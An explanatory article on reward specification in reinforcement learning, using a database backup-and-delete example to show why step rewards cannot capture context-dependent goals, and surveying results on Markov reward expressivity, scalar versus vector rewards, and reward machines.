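# Reward specification for actions whose value depends on wider context

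## What does it mean for an action's value to depend on its context?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Reward specification means writing that rule so that the behaviour with the highest total reward is also the behaviour the designer wanted.

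A reward function usually scores behaviour one step at a time, but the value of a step often depends on things outside it, such as what came before it or what the whole plan is for. In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent for a simulated household that pursues "enrichment", among other things. In a dark room, reading a book adds to the agent's enrichment only if it has already switched on the light, even though the act of reading is the same either way.

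### A database agent

Suppose a software agent manages a database in which one table is due for removal and initially has no backup. The agent can back up the table once, for a reward of −1, which reflects the time and storage used. It can also delete the table or stop, and either action ends the run. Stopping earns 0. Deleting the table earns +10 if a backup exists and −20 if not.

Only four runs are possible. The agent can stop at once, for a total of 0, or delete at once, for −20. It can also back up and then stop, for −1, or back up and then delete, for −1 + 10 = +9, which is the highest total.

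### The basic terms

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes it as a loop in which the agent observes the situation, acts, receives a reward and enters a new situation.

A state, $s$, describes the situation at one moment. The database example has a state with no backup, a state with a backup, and a final state in which the run is over. An action, $a$, is something the agent can do in a state.

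A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For the database, one policy is "back up first, then delete" and another is "back up first, then stop".

A trajectory, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$, is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. The policy and the environment together determine how likely each trajectory is.

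The reward for a step, $r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, depends on the current state, the action and the next state. A reward that depends on nothing else is a Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, and describes reward as a stand-in for the immediate worth of a state of affairs. One of its examples is the cost of buying a solar panel. The reward on the day of purchase reflects only the price, so the electricity the panel will save has to be counted in later rewards.

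The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, with later ones possibly scaled down:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting also keeps the return finite when a run has no end, if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. One can read $1 - \gamma$ as the chance that the run breaks off at the next step. Runs in the database example last at most two steps, so they need no discounting, and $\gamma$ is 1 unless stated otherwise.

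Value is the return to expect. It comes in two forms, one for a state and one for an action in a state:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$

$V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward that the agent will collect on average from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the average total if the agent takes action $a$ first and then follows $\pi$. The superscript matters because the expected return is undefined without a policy to specify how the agent will act.

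The advantage of an action compares it with the policy's average from the same state:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

A positive advantage means the action does better than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. The optimal advantage compares the action with the best one available, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for every worse one.

### One reward, two values

Reward and value meet in a single equation:

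$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

The first term on the right is the reward for the step, and the second is the value of everything that follows. Value therefore already includes the future, while reward is usually local to the step.

In the database, backing up as the first move earns −1 and leads to the state with a backup. If the agent's policy is to delete from there, that state has a value of +10, so backing up is worth −1 + 10 = +9. If the policy is to stop, the state has a value of 0, so backing up is worth −1.

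| First action | Reward | Value if the agent deletes after a backup | Value if the agent stops after a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up | −1 | +9 | −1 |
| Delete | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Backing up has a reward of −1 in both cases, and the action and state are the same. Only the agent's later behaviour differs, but this changes backing up from the best first move to one worse than doing nothing.

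In intermediate cases, the agent deletes with probability $p$ once a backup exists and otherwise stops. Backing up is then worth $-1 + 10p$, which beats stopping immediately only if $p$ is above 0.1. To decide whether the backup was a good move, a judge therefore has to estimate $p$, even if nobody asked for an estimate.

The advantage varies in the same way. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between backing up and stopping, and always deletes once it has a backup. Its average return from the start is 4.5, so backing up has an advantage of +4.5 and stopping has an advantage of −4.5. Measured against the best available action instead, their advantages are 0 and −9. Deleting immediately has an advantage of −24.5 against the average return and −29 against the best action.

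An agent that ignores the future gets this example wrong. With $\gamma = 0$, it values each action only by its immediate reward, so it chooses stopping (0) over backing up (−1) and can never get the +9. Murphy calls such an agent "myopic". Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, makes the general point that maximising immediate reward can cut off access to later rewards and so lower the total.

The same holds for local scoring, which means judging each action separately from the rest of the run or plan. A scorer who sees only the backup step sees a small penalty. That is the step's correct reward, but it is a poor guide to whether the agent should have made the backup.

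An action's value is different from a run's return. The return is known once the run is over and the agent has backed up, deleted, and collected +9, whereas the value of backing up is a forecast made before the deletion. Zhang and colleagues make this distinction for their household agent. They compute its score on a completed trajectory and contrast it with the value function of reinforcement learning, which is an expectation that depends on the policy.

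### Four kinds of context

"Context" covers several different things, and the database contains four of them.

An action's value can depend on what has already happened. Deleting the table earns +10 if somebody has made a backup and −20 if nobody has, so the reward itself changes along with the value. Whether a Markov reward can handle this depends on what the state records. If the state includes a flag for the backup, the two deletions are the same action in two different states, and the reward can differ between them. If the state records only that the table exists, no function of the state and action can give the two deletions different rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* likewise treats the Markov property as a restriction on the state, which must contain every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future.

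*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) works through a similar case, in which an office robot must not let mail sit in the mailroom for more than ten minutes. A description of where the robot is and whether mail is waiting does not include how long the mail has waited. The designer can add the waiting time to the state so that step-by-step rewards work again, but this adds states and makes the model clumsier.

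The agent's future actions are a separate kind of context, and they move the backup's value between +9 and −1. More detail about the past wouldn't settle the value, since the past is the same in both cases. The reward function doesn't need fixing either, because the task reward for a backup really is −1. The step lacks information about the policy, which may still be changing while the agent learns. A backup that was pointless early in training, when the agent usually stopped after making one, can become the right move later without any change to the database or the reward.

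An action's value can also depend on the other actions taken with it. From the start, a backup with nothing after it totals −1 and a deletion with nothing before it totals −20, so scoring them separately and adding the results gives −21. Backing up first and then deleting earns +9, a difference of 30. The +9 can't be cleanly credited to either action, because each depends on the other.

An action's value can depend on its context even when the return is a plain sum. Boutilier and colleagues start from a more general case, in which the agent's preferences assign a number to each whole history, and they treat summing step rewards as an extra assumption that makes the problem manageable. The database example satisfies that assumption, since −1 and +10 add up to +9. The two actions still interact, because the backup changes the state in which the deletion takes place. A designer who adds up step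 rewards can therefore still describe plans whose parts are useless alone.

The last kind of context is the goal. Everything so far assumed that the user wanted the table gone. Suppose another user wants a safe copy and wants the original left alone. The run "back up, then stop" fails the first user and is exactly right for the second, though every state and action in it is the same. A common way to write this down, which Murphy sets out, is a reward that takes the goal as an extra input:

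$$R(s, a \mid g) = 1 \text{ if } s = g, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Let $g$ be "backup exists, table gone" for the first user and "backup exists, table intact" for the second. A state that earns 1 under one goal earns 0 under the other. Zhang and colleagues use a graded version. Their agent's actions produce gains along seven dimensions, including achievement, stimulation and environmental security, and a fixed list of weights, which they call a persona, sets how much each dimension counts. Two agents with different weights can go through the same day in the same house and get different scores.

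These four can occur together, as they do in the database example, but they are worth separating because each needs a different remedy. An agent with the correct goal may still not know whether a backup already exists, and remembering the backup does not help if the agent has the wrong goal.

### The two jobs of reward

So far, the rewards in the example have only defined the task. Following Sorg's *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), Abel and colleagues note that a reward can also supply the "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn to solve it. In standard practice, one reward function does both. Sorg objects that this confounds the two uses, because it assumes without argument that the agent's goals should be the same as the designer's.

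In chess, rewarding wins and penalizing losses specifies the task exactly, but the agent gets this signal only once per game, which makes it hard to learn from. Sorg suggests that it might help to reward the agent for capturing the opponent's queen as well, even though that isn't the designer's goal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives nearly the opposite advice. It recommends rewarding what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it, because an agent rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them and lose the game.

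The two positions are closer than they look. Sorg keeps two reward functions. One belongs to the designer and measures how well the agent has done. The other belongs to the agent and drives its learning. The designer then looks for the agent reward that leads to the best results on the designer's own measure:

$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{designer's return} \mid \text{the agent acts on } R\big]$$

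Under this scheme, a reward for capturing queens is acceptable only if it leads to more wins, and the designer checks this by counting wins. The textbook warning applies to a designer who has a single reward function and no separate count of wins.

Sorg tested the idea in a small grid world with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer's reward was 0.04 for eating a worm and 1.0 for eating a fish, but the agent could eat a fish only if it first carried an uneaten worm to it. For each run length from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, Sorg searched for the reward that made a simple learning agent score highest by the designer's measure. At every length, the agent scored higher with the reward found by the search than with the designer's own reward. The gap was small up to about 25,000 steps. Beyond 40,000 it was roughly 450 points, on totals that never exceeded about 3,000.

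Sorg found the better rewards by brute-force search in a toy world, a method most designers cannot use. Still, the result shows that the reward function that best specifies a task need not be the best one for training an agent to do it. Sorg attributes the benefit to the agent's limits. A second reward function helps when the agent cannot plan or learn well enough to do the task with the first.

Failures of step-by-step reward often come from confusing the two jobs. Suppose the database agent is slow to learn why backups are useful because the first thing it learns about them is that each one gives a reward of −1. The designer has worked out that a backup is worth +9, so they replace the −1 with an immediate reward of +9. (Some bonuses provably leave the best policy unchanged whatever the task, but the designer hasn't checked whether this is one of them.) Backing up and then deleting now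 earns 9 + 10 = 19 and is still the best run. But backing up and then stopping earns 9, exactly what the finished job used to earn, even though that run is worth −1 under the task's own reward. The new reward includes the +10 for the deletion in advance, and the agent keeps it whether or not it deletes anything.

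## Can a reward given one step at a time express any goal?

In the database example, the reward for deleting the table depends on whether a backup exists. A simpler reward would give each action one fixed score in all circumstances: $b$ for backing up, $d$ for deleting and 0 for stopping. The designer wants a backup alone and a deletion alone each to total less than stopping at once, and the two together to total more:

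$$b < 0, \qquad d < 0, \qquad b + d > 0$$

No pair of numbers meets all three conditions, because two negative numbers cannot have a positive sum. Discounting the second score doesn't help, since $b + \gamma d$ is still negative. A better learning algorithm doesn't help either, because the reward ranks the runs wrongly before any learning starts.

The contradiction goes away once the state includes the backup flag, because deletion can then have two scores, $d_0$ without a backup and $d_1$ with one. The designer needs $b < 0$, $d_0 < 0$ and $b + d_1 > 0$, which the original rewards of −1, −20 and +10 satisfy. It is less clear whether a reward that can depend on everything in the state can express every goal.

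### The reward hypothesis

In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives.

Nobody can test this without first defining a goal and what it means for a reward to capture one. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat rewards as a kind of language. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, they argue, and gets its meaning from the preferences about behaviour that it stands for. Abel and colleagues had earlier tried three definitions of a task:

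- **A set of acceptable policies.** A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies share the highest value from the start state and every other policy has a lower one.
- **An ordering of policies.** The designer can rank some policies as excellent, some as adequate and some as bad, and leave the rest unranked.
- **An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length.** This allows tasks such as reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a subgoal in under twenty.

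For each definition, they proved that there is at least one environment and one task in it that no Markov reward can express. (Abel and Ho's informal restatement has such a task in every finite environment. That is too strong, since in an environment that allows only one policy any reward will do.)

Their counterexample has two states and two actions. The actions could be, for example, running a safety check and skipping it, and the agent visits both states whatever it does. Suppose the designer accepts any policy that includes at least one check and considers all three such policies equally good. Write $V_{CS}$ for the value of checking in the first state and skipping in the second, and so on. If $V_{CC} = V_{CS}$, then checking and skipping must earn the same reward in the second state. If $V_{CC} = V_{SC}$, they must earn the same reward in the first. Skipping both checks then has the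 same value as the other three policies, so the one policy the designer rejects is also optimal.

Behind this is an identity that holds for every Markov reward in this environment:

$$V_{CC} + V_{SS} = V_{CS} + V_{SC}$$

Each side contains the reward for checking and the reward for skipping once in each state, so the totals must match.

The designer can avoid this problem by requiring only that the acceptable policies beat the bad one, not that they be equally good. A reward for each check is then enough, and it ranks two checks first, one check second and no checks last. But even by this looser standard, no Markov reward can express the task of checking in exactly one of the two states. Both $V_{CS}$ and $V_{SC}$ would have to exceed both $V_{CC}$ and $V_{SS}$, which would make the right-hand side of the identity larger than the left. The fixed scores for the database fail for the same reason,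 because the totals for doing neither action and for doing both have the same sum as the totals for doing each action alone.

Such tasks also arise outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and checked 200 sets per setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. Fewer sets had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies were less alike, although they caution that such trends may depend on the environments they chose. A more familiar example is a grid world in which the agent may move in any of four directions as long as it always moves in the same one. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward can make these four policies better than all the others.

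### How to find a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that there is none. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

Here $\rho_{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ under policy $\pi$, with later visits discounted. In a known environment, the designer can calculate these weights, so only the rewards are unknown.

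For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm first lists the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. It then requires all acceptable policies to have the same value, which must exceed the value of every fringe policy by at least $\epsilon$. These requirements are linear, so a linear program can find the rewards that maximize $\epsilon$. If the largest $\epsilon$ is positive, the algorithm returns those rewards, and otherwise no suitable reward exists.

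Comparing the acceptable policies with the fringe is enough because a series of improvements, each in a single state, can turn any bad policy into an optimal one. The series must eventually enter the acceptable set, and it can only do so from the fringe. So if the acceptable policies beat the fringe, they also beat every policy below it.

For the task of checking in exactly one state, the fringe contains the policy that checks twice and the one that never checks. The constraints require $V_{CC}$ and $V_{SS}$ each to be at least $\epsilon$ below the value shared by the acceptable policies. But the identity makes the average of $V_{CC}$ and $V_{SS}$ equal to that shared value, so $\epsilon$ cannot be positive.

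The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the designer has to know the environment and list the acceptable policies. An environment with ten states and three actions in each state has 59,049 deterministic policies. A reward found for one environment may also fail in another. Abel and colleagues prove that even when a task can be expressed by a reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them.

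### Five conditions on preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain what inexpressible tasks have in common. They start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent such preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Their definition of reward is slightly more general than usual because the discount factor can vary with the transition.

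Completeness requires that, for every pair of outcomes, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This rules out goals that treat two things as incomparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) gives happiness and justice as a possible example. Transitivity rules out cycles, in which the designer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Independence requires that a preference between two plans stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option, which rules out goals that limit an average. Suppose an agent should earn as much as possible while keeping average downtime at or below one hour. Plan A earns 4 with one hour of downtime, and plan B earns 8 with two hours, so A is better because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent carries out its plan or does nothing, which earns 0 and has no downtime.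 A then earns 2 on average with half an hour of downtime, and B earns 4 with one hour. Both are within the limit, so B is now better. Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that constrained problems like this can violate independence.

Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out absolute priorities. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative. A large penalty doesn't capture this. With a penalty of 1,000,000 for the disaster and a reward of 10 for success, the agent still prefers the risky plan to doing nothing whenever the chance of disaster is below about 1 in 100,000. Shakerinava and colleagues instead use two numbers, so that the agent compares plans on safety first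 and uses ordinary reward only to break ties.

Preferences that meet these four conditions have a utility function $u$ over whole histories, by a classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The designer can turn it into step rewards by paying the agent the change in utility at each step:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far and $t$ is the new step. In the database example, the history "back up" has a utility of −1 and "back up, delete" has a utility of 9, so the deletion earns 9 − (−1) = 10. This reward works for every goal that meets the four conditions, but calculating it may require the entire history.

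The fifth condition, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, removes the need for memory. It requires that putting the same step in front of two continuations, $A$ and $B$, only scale the difference between them:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1$$

An earlier step can therefore make a later choice matter less, but it can't change which option is better. The database example violates this condition if the history records only the names of the actions. Deleting is 20 worse than stopping without a backup and 10 better after one, so the factor $\gamma(t)$ would have to be −0.5. If each observation includes the backup flag, the two deletions are different events and the violation disappears. The task of checking in exactly one state violates the same condition, because the right choice in the second state depends on the choice in the first.

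Bowling and colleagues say their theorem neither confirms nor refutes Sutton's hypothesis. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that the theorem settles the hypothesis in axiomatic terms, but argues that open-ended evolution is a kind of goal-directed behaviour outside its scope. The theorem supports the hypothesis only if a designer's real goals meet the five conditions, and goals that involve average limits or absolute priorities do not.

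### Several objectives, risk and lost options

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine whether a reward given one step at a time can express three common kinds of goal. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just make the right one optimal. If the task were only to make a single policy with one fixed action per state optimal, the question would be trivial, because some reward can do this for any such policy. They choose the stricter standard because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters.

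With several objectives, they prove that one Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a fixed weighted sum of the separate rewards. Suppose an agent serves two users, and the designer scores each policy by the smaller of the two users' average rewards. At each step the agent can give one unit to either user, and the right choice may depend on who has received more so far. No single Markov reward gives this ranking, except in special cases such as when the same user always has the lower average.

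Markov rewards also generally cannot express caution about risk. A designer might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually describe such caution with a curved utility function, under which each extra unit is worth less than the last. Skalse and Abate prove that for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories identically, their returns can differ only by a change of scale and a constant. So no Markov reward can have a return equal to the logarithm of the original return, for example. The proof covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions. In a particular environment where each state can be reached in only one way, a designer may still be able to build the curve into the final rewards, but this takes detailed knowledge of the environment and may not work in another one.

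The third kind of goal, which Skalse and Abate call "modal", concerns what the agent could do. Their example is that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever does. For any one environment, a designer can write a suitable reward by working out which states allow a return and penalising the rest. But no single reward works in every environment, unless the goal doesn't really depend on what is possible. The database agent could similarly be told to keep the table recoverable at all times. If the company starts making its own nightly copies, a deletion that used to be irreversible becomes harmless, and the old penalty for it is wrong.

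### Is a single number enough?

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton go further than the reward hypothesis and propose that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They argue that a single number can represent weighted objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They prefer one general method to separate methods for multiple objectives or risk, because solving the general problem also solves the special cases. In their best-known example, an agent earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect many, it might have to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

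Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that an agent should receive a vector of rewards, with one entry for each objective. They argue that vector rewards are more general, since a single reward is a vector with one entry. They also point out that weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose three plans give two users rewards of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). For any weights that add up to 1, the balanced plan scores 4 and at least one of the lopsided plans scores 5 or more. Tossing a coin to choose between the lopsided plans also gives each user more on average, 5 instead of 4, but one user gets nothing on every toss. A designer who wants both users served every time needs something other than a weighted sum.

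Silver and his co-authors are right that a single reward can express objectives combined with fixed weights. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that optimizing such a combination is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with the weighted sum as the reward. Given Skalse and Abate's result, they are right about risk only if the state includes enough of the past. Vamplew and colleagues are clearly right about absolute priorities, since no single number can represent them.

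The other arguments for vectors are practical, and they apply even where one number would be enough. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when the designer changes the weights, and people can check which trade-off led to a bad decision. Vamplew and colleagues also think a single unbounded objective is dangerous, and compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment of a machine that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. But someone still has to decide how to trade off the vector's entries, and Vamplew and colleagues concede that their approach would not guarantee control over a superhuman system.

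*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues for abolishing the reward function, partly because no known method breaks the value function of a game as large as Zelda into manageable parts. This objection is about learning and planning, and a reward could still express the goal of winning Zelda.

### Can the history go into the state?

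A natural response to the impossibility results is to add the history to the state, which turns a reward that depends on the past into a Markov reward. A Markov reward can then express every goal that meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth. In the task of checking in exactly one state, for example, the second state needs to record whether the agent checked in the first.

Memory also lets a reward given one step at a time express caution about the total reward in a run. Suppose the designer values a total of $G$ at $\sqrt{G}$ and rewards the agent at each step with the change in this value. An agent with nothing so far gets 2.24 from a sure 5, against an average of 1.66 from a 50% chance of 11, so it takes the sure 5. An agent that already has 100 gets 0.25 from the sure 5 and an average of 0.27 from the gamble, so it gambles. The better choice depends on the running total, so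 the agent has to remember it. Abel and Ho describe recent work that uses such a total for goals like keeping the return within a certain range.

The cost can be high. With two actions per step, there are more than a million possible action sequences after 20 steps. If each is a separate state, the agent will rarely visit the same one twice and will have little chance to learn from experience. Abel and colleagues restrict themselves to Markov rewards partly for this reason, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to calculate a reward that depends on the full history. Often a short summary is enough, such as a flag or a running total, but the designer has to know what to keep. (Reward machines, which *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes as a recent trend, keep such a summary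 in a small automaton. Another option is to score the whole trajectory at once.)

Memory does not help with goals that fail the first four conditions, because those conditions already apply to complete histories. A reward still cannot express a limit on average downtime, absolute priorities or incomparable values. Whether memory is enough for the agent with two users depends on what the designer means by fairness. It is enough if the aim is to raise the smaller of the two totals in each run, since each complete history then has a definite score. It is not enough if the aim is to raise the smaller of the two users' average totals, because a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) is then better than either outcome, and a coin toss cannot have a higher expected utility than both of its outcomes.

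Penalties for variance are a harder case. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. With a large enough penalty, the best policy is to choose the other number, so that the total is always 1. They note that adding the first number to the state solves the problem. A reward can then make this policy optimal, but it still can't reproduce the designer's whole ranking. If the score is the mean minus the variance, a sure 0 scores 0 and a sure 10 scores 10, but a fair coin toss between them scores 5 − 25 = −20. Expected utility can't rank a gamble below both of its possible results, however much of the past the state includes.

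Goals about what the agent could do have a different problem, since a history records only what happened. Suppose the database agent deletes the table at two companies, one of which keeps a nightly copy that the agent cannot observe. The two histories are identical, but only the company with the copy can recover its data.

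## How can a reward take account of what has already happened?

Many rewards depend on only a small part of the past. Thiébaux and her co-authors describe a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Whether the robot should offer a pill now depends on when the patient last took one, and a description of the room's current state doesn't include that.

Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, treat this as a decision process with history-dependent rewards. It differs from a Markov decision process only in that the reward takes the whole sequence of states so far as its input:

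$$r_t = R(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

The next state still depends only on the current state and action. The policy, however, may now need the history as well.

The number of possible histories multiplies with every step, so making each one a separate state is rarely practical. Even a summary of the history can have too many possible values. Suppose a robot can go to any of ten rooms at each move and earns a reward the first time it enters each one. The reward depends only on which rooms the robot has visited, but there are 1,024 possible sets of rooms, and every extra room doubles the number. Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) point out in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* that including all the places visited so far in the state makes the state space grow exponentially.

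If only one room matters, a single bit is enough to record whether the robot has been there. Thiébaux and colleagues use the same example of a goal that is rewarded only the first time it is reached. An optimal policy for the process enlarged with this memory is also optimal for the original process, so the designer can safely solve the enlarged one instead. The hard part is finding the smallest sufficient memory.

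### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment and keeps this memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a set of machine states, a starting state and two functions. It also needs a labelling function $L$, which turns each step in the environment into a set of events, such as "backup made" or "table deleted".

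At each step, the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and reaches $s'$. The labelling function reports the events $L(s,a,s')$. If the machine is in state $u$, these events determine its next state and the agent's reward:

$$u' = \delta_u\big(u, L(s,a,s')\big), \qquad r = \delta_r\big(u, L(s,a,s')\big)$$

The database agent needs a machine with two states, plus an end state:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
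|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | Backup made | Backup exists | −1 |
| No backup | Table deleted | End | −20 |
| No backup | Agent stops | End | 0 |
| Backup exists | Table deleted | End | +10 |
| Backup exists | Agent stops | End | 0 |

The table has no row for a second backup because the agent can make only one. If the agent backs up and then deletes, the machine outputs −1 and moves to "backup exists", then outputs +10 and ends.

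The environment's own state only has to record whether the table exists. That alone doesn't determine the reward for a deletion, but the pair $(s, u)$ does. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore define a larger Markov decision process whose states are these pairs. Any policy for the pairs has the same expected return in the larger process as in the original problem, so ordinary learning algorithms work again. The number of pairs stays manageable if the machine is small. An environment with 1,000 states and a machine with five states give at most 5,000 pairs, however long the run is.

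For the database, the product is the same as adding the backup flag by hand. An ordinary Markov reward is a machine with only one state.

### Using one experience several times

A reward machine is more useful than a hand-made flag because the learning algorithm can read its rules. Suppose the agent deletes the table without a backup and gets −20. The algorithm can work out from the rules that the same deletion would have earned +10 if a backup had existed, so the agent can learn both outcomes from one mistake.

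Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM. For every real step, it creates one training example for each possible machine state $\bar u$:

$$\big(s, \bar u\big),\; a,\; \delta_r\big(\bar u, L(s,a,s')\big),\; \big(s', \delta_u(\bar u, L(s,a,s'))\big)$$

This is valid because the machine state affects only the reward and the memory, so the action would have moved the environment from $s$ to $s'$ with the same probability in any machine state. With tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value estimate for each state and action, CRM still converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

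Toro Icarte and colleagues tested CRM on a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints. The robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points as many times as it could. It received a reward of 1,000 for each lap and a small penalty for using force. They compared three methods, all based on the learning algorithm DDPG, and averaged the results over 20 runs. By the end of training, the robot completed about nine laps with CRM and about six with a hierarchical method, which trains a separate policy for each move between machine states. DDPG alone did no better than random behaviour, even after 30 million training steps.

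The plain DDPG agent also had the machine state as an input, which made the reward Markov again, but that wasn't enough for the agent to find the reward. The hierarchical agent's policies learned to reach the next point as fast as possible, so the robot arrived at full speed and overshot, while the CRM agent learned to slow down before turning.

CRM's advantage depends on the task. The robot can reach one point by accident while heading for the other, which makes the counterfactual examples useful. In another task, the robot had to pass a series of points and earned the 1,000 only at the last one. There the hierarchical method did best, reaching the end in under 90 steps, and CRM was unreliable. CRM also takes more computing time. On a set of ten ball-touching tasks it took about 23 hours, compared with 3 for the same algorithm without it. (Toro Icarte and colleagues also derive intermediate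 rewards from the machine, which helped in grid worlds but not in continuous ones.)

### Temporal logic and the limits of finite memory

A designer may find it easier to state a condition on the past than to draw up a machine. Suppose other programs can write to the table, which makes an earlier backup out of date. The designer wants to reward a deletion only if the backup is current. In the past-tense temporal logic that Thiébaux and colleagues describe, this condition is one line:

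$$\text{delete} \;\wedge\; \big(\neg\,\text{write} \;\; \mathsf{S} \;\; \text{backup}\big)$$

The symbol $\mathsf{S}$ means "since". The formula is true if the agent is deleting the table now, made a backup at some point, and nothing has written to the table since then. Software can translate such formulas into the extra state variables they require. Making the same change to the reward machine adds a row in which a write moves the machine from "backup exists" back to "no backup".

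*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the difference as one between saying what should happen and giving a procedure for assigning rewards. For finite histories, the choice is mostly a matter of convenience. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, note that one widely used logic for such histories can describe exactly the patterns that a finite-state machine can recognise.

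When a run has no end, linear temporal logic can require that the agent always makes another backup sooner or later. No finite history can show whether the agent has met this requirement, since it may still make the next backup later. A reward machine cannot express the requirement, according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*.

A machine with finite memory also can't count without a limit. Suppose an agent may back up any number of tables and should then delete exactly that many. If there are at most 100 tables, a machine can keep count with about a hundred states. If there is no maximum, every finite machine eventually runs out of states, and two different counts lead to the same state. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a similar example, a reward that depends on how often the agent has visited a state, and suggest that an external memory could help.

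### Learning the machine from data

So far the designer has supplied the machine, but in some tasks nobody knows which past events matter. The agent sees only that the same action sometimes earns a reward and sometimes does not.

Gaon and Brafman's agent records its runs and labels each by whether it earned the reward. A separate algorithm then looks for a finite-state machine that accepts the successful histories and rejects the others. The agent adds the machine's state to its own state and continues learning. They tried two algorithms for finding the machine. L*, a standard algorithm, needs the labels of particular histories, which the agent obtains by trying to act them out. State merging uses the runs already recorded and combines states that seem equivalent. They prove that an agent using L* eventually reaches an optimal policy if it keeps exploring and a finite-state machine can recognise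 the pattern of rewards.

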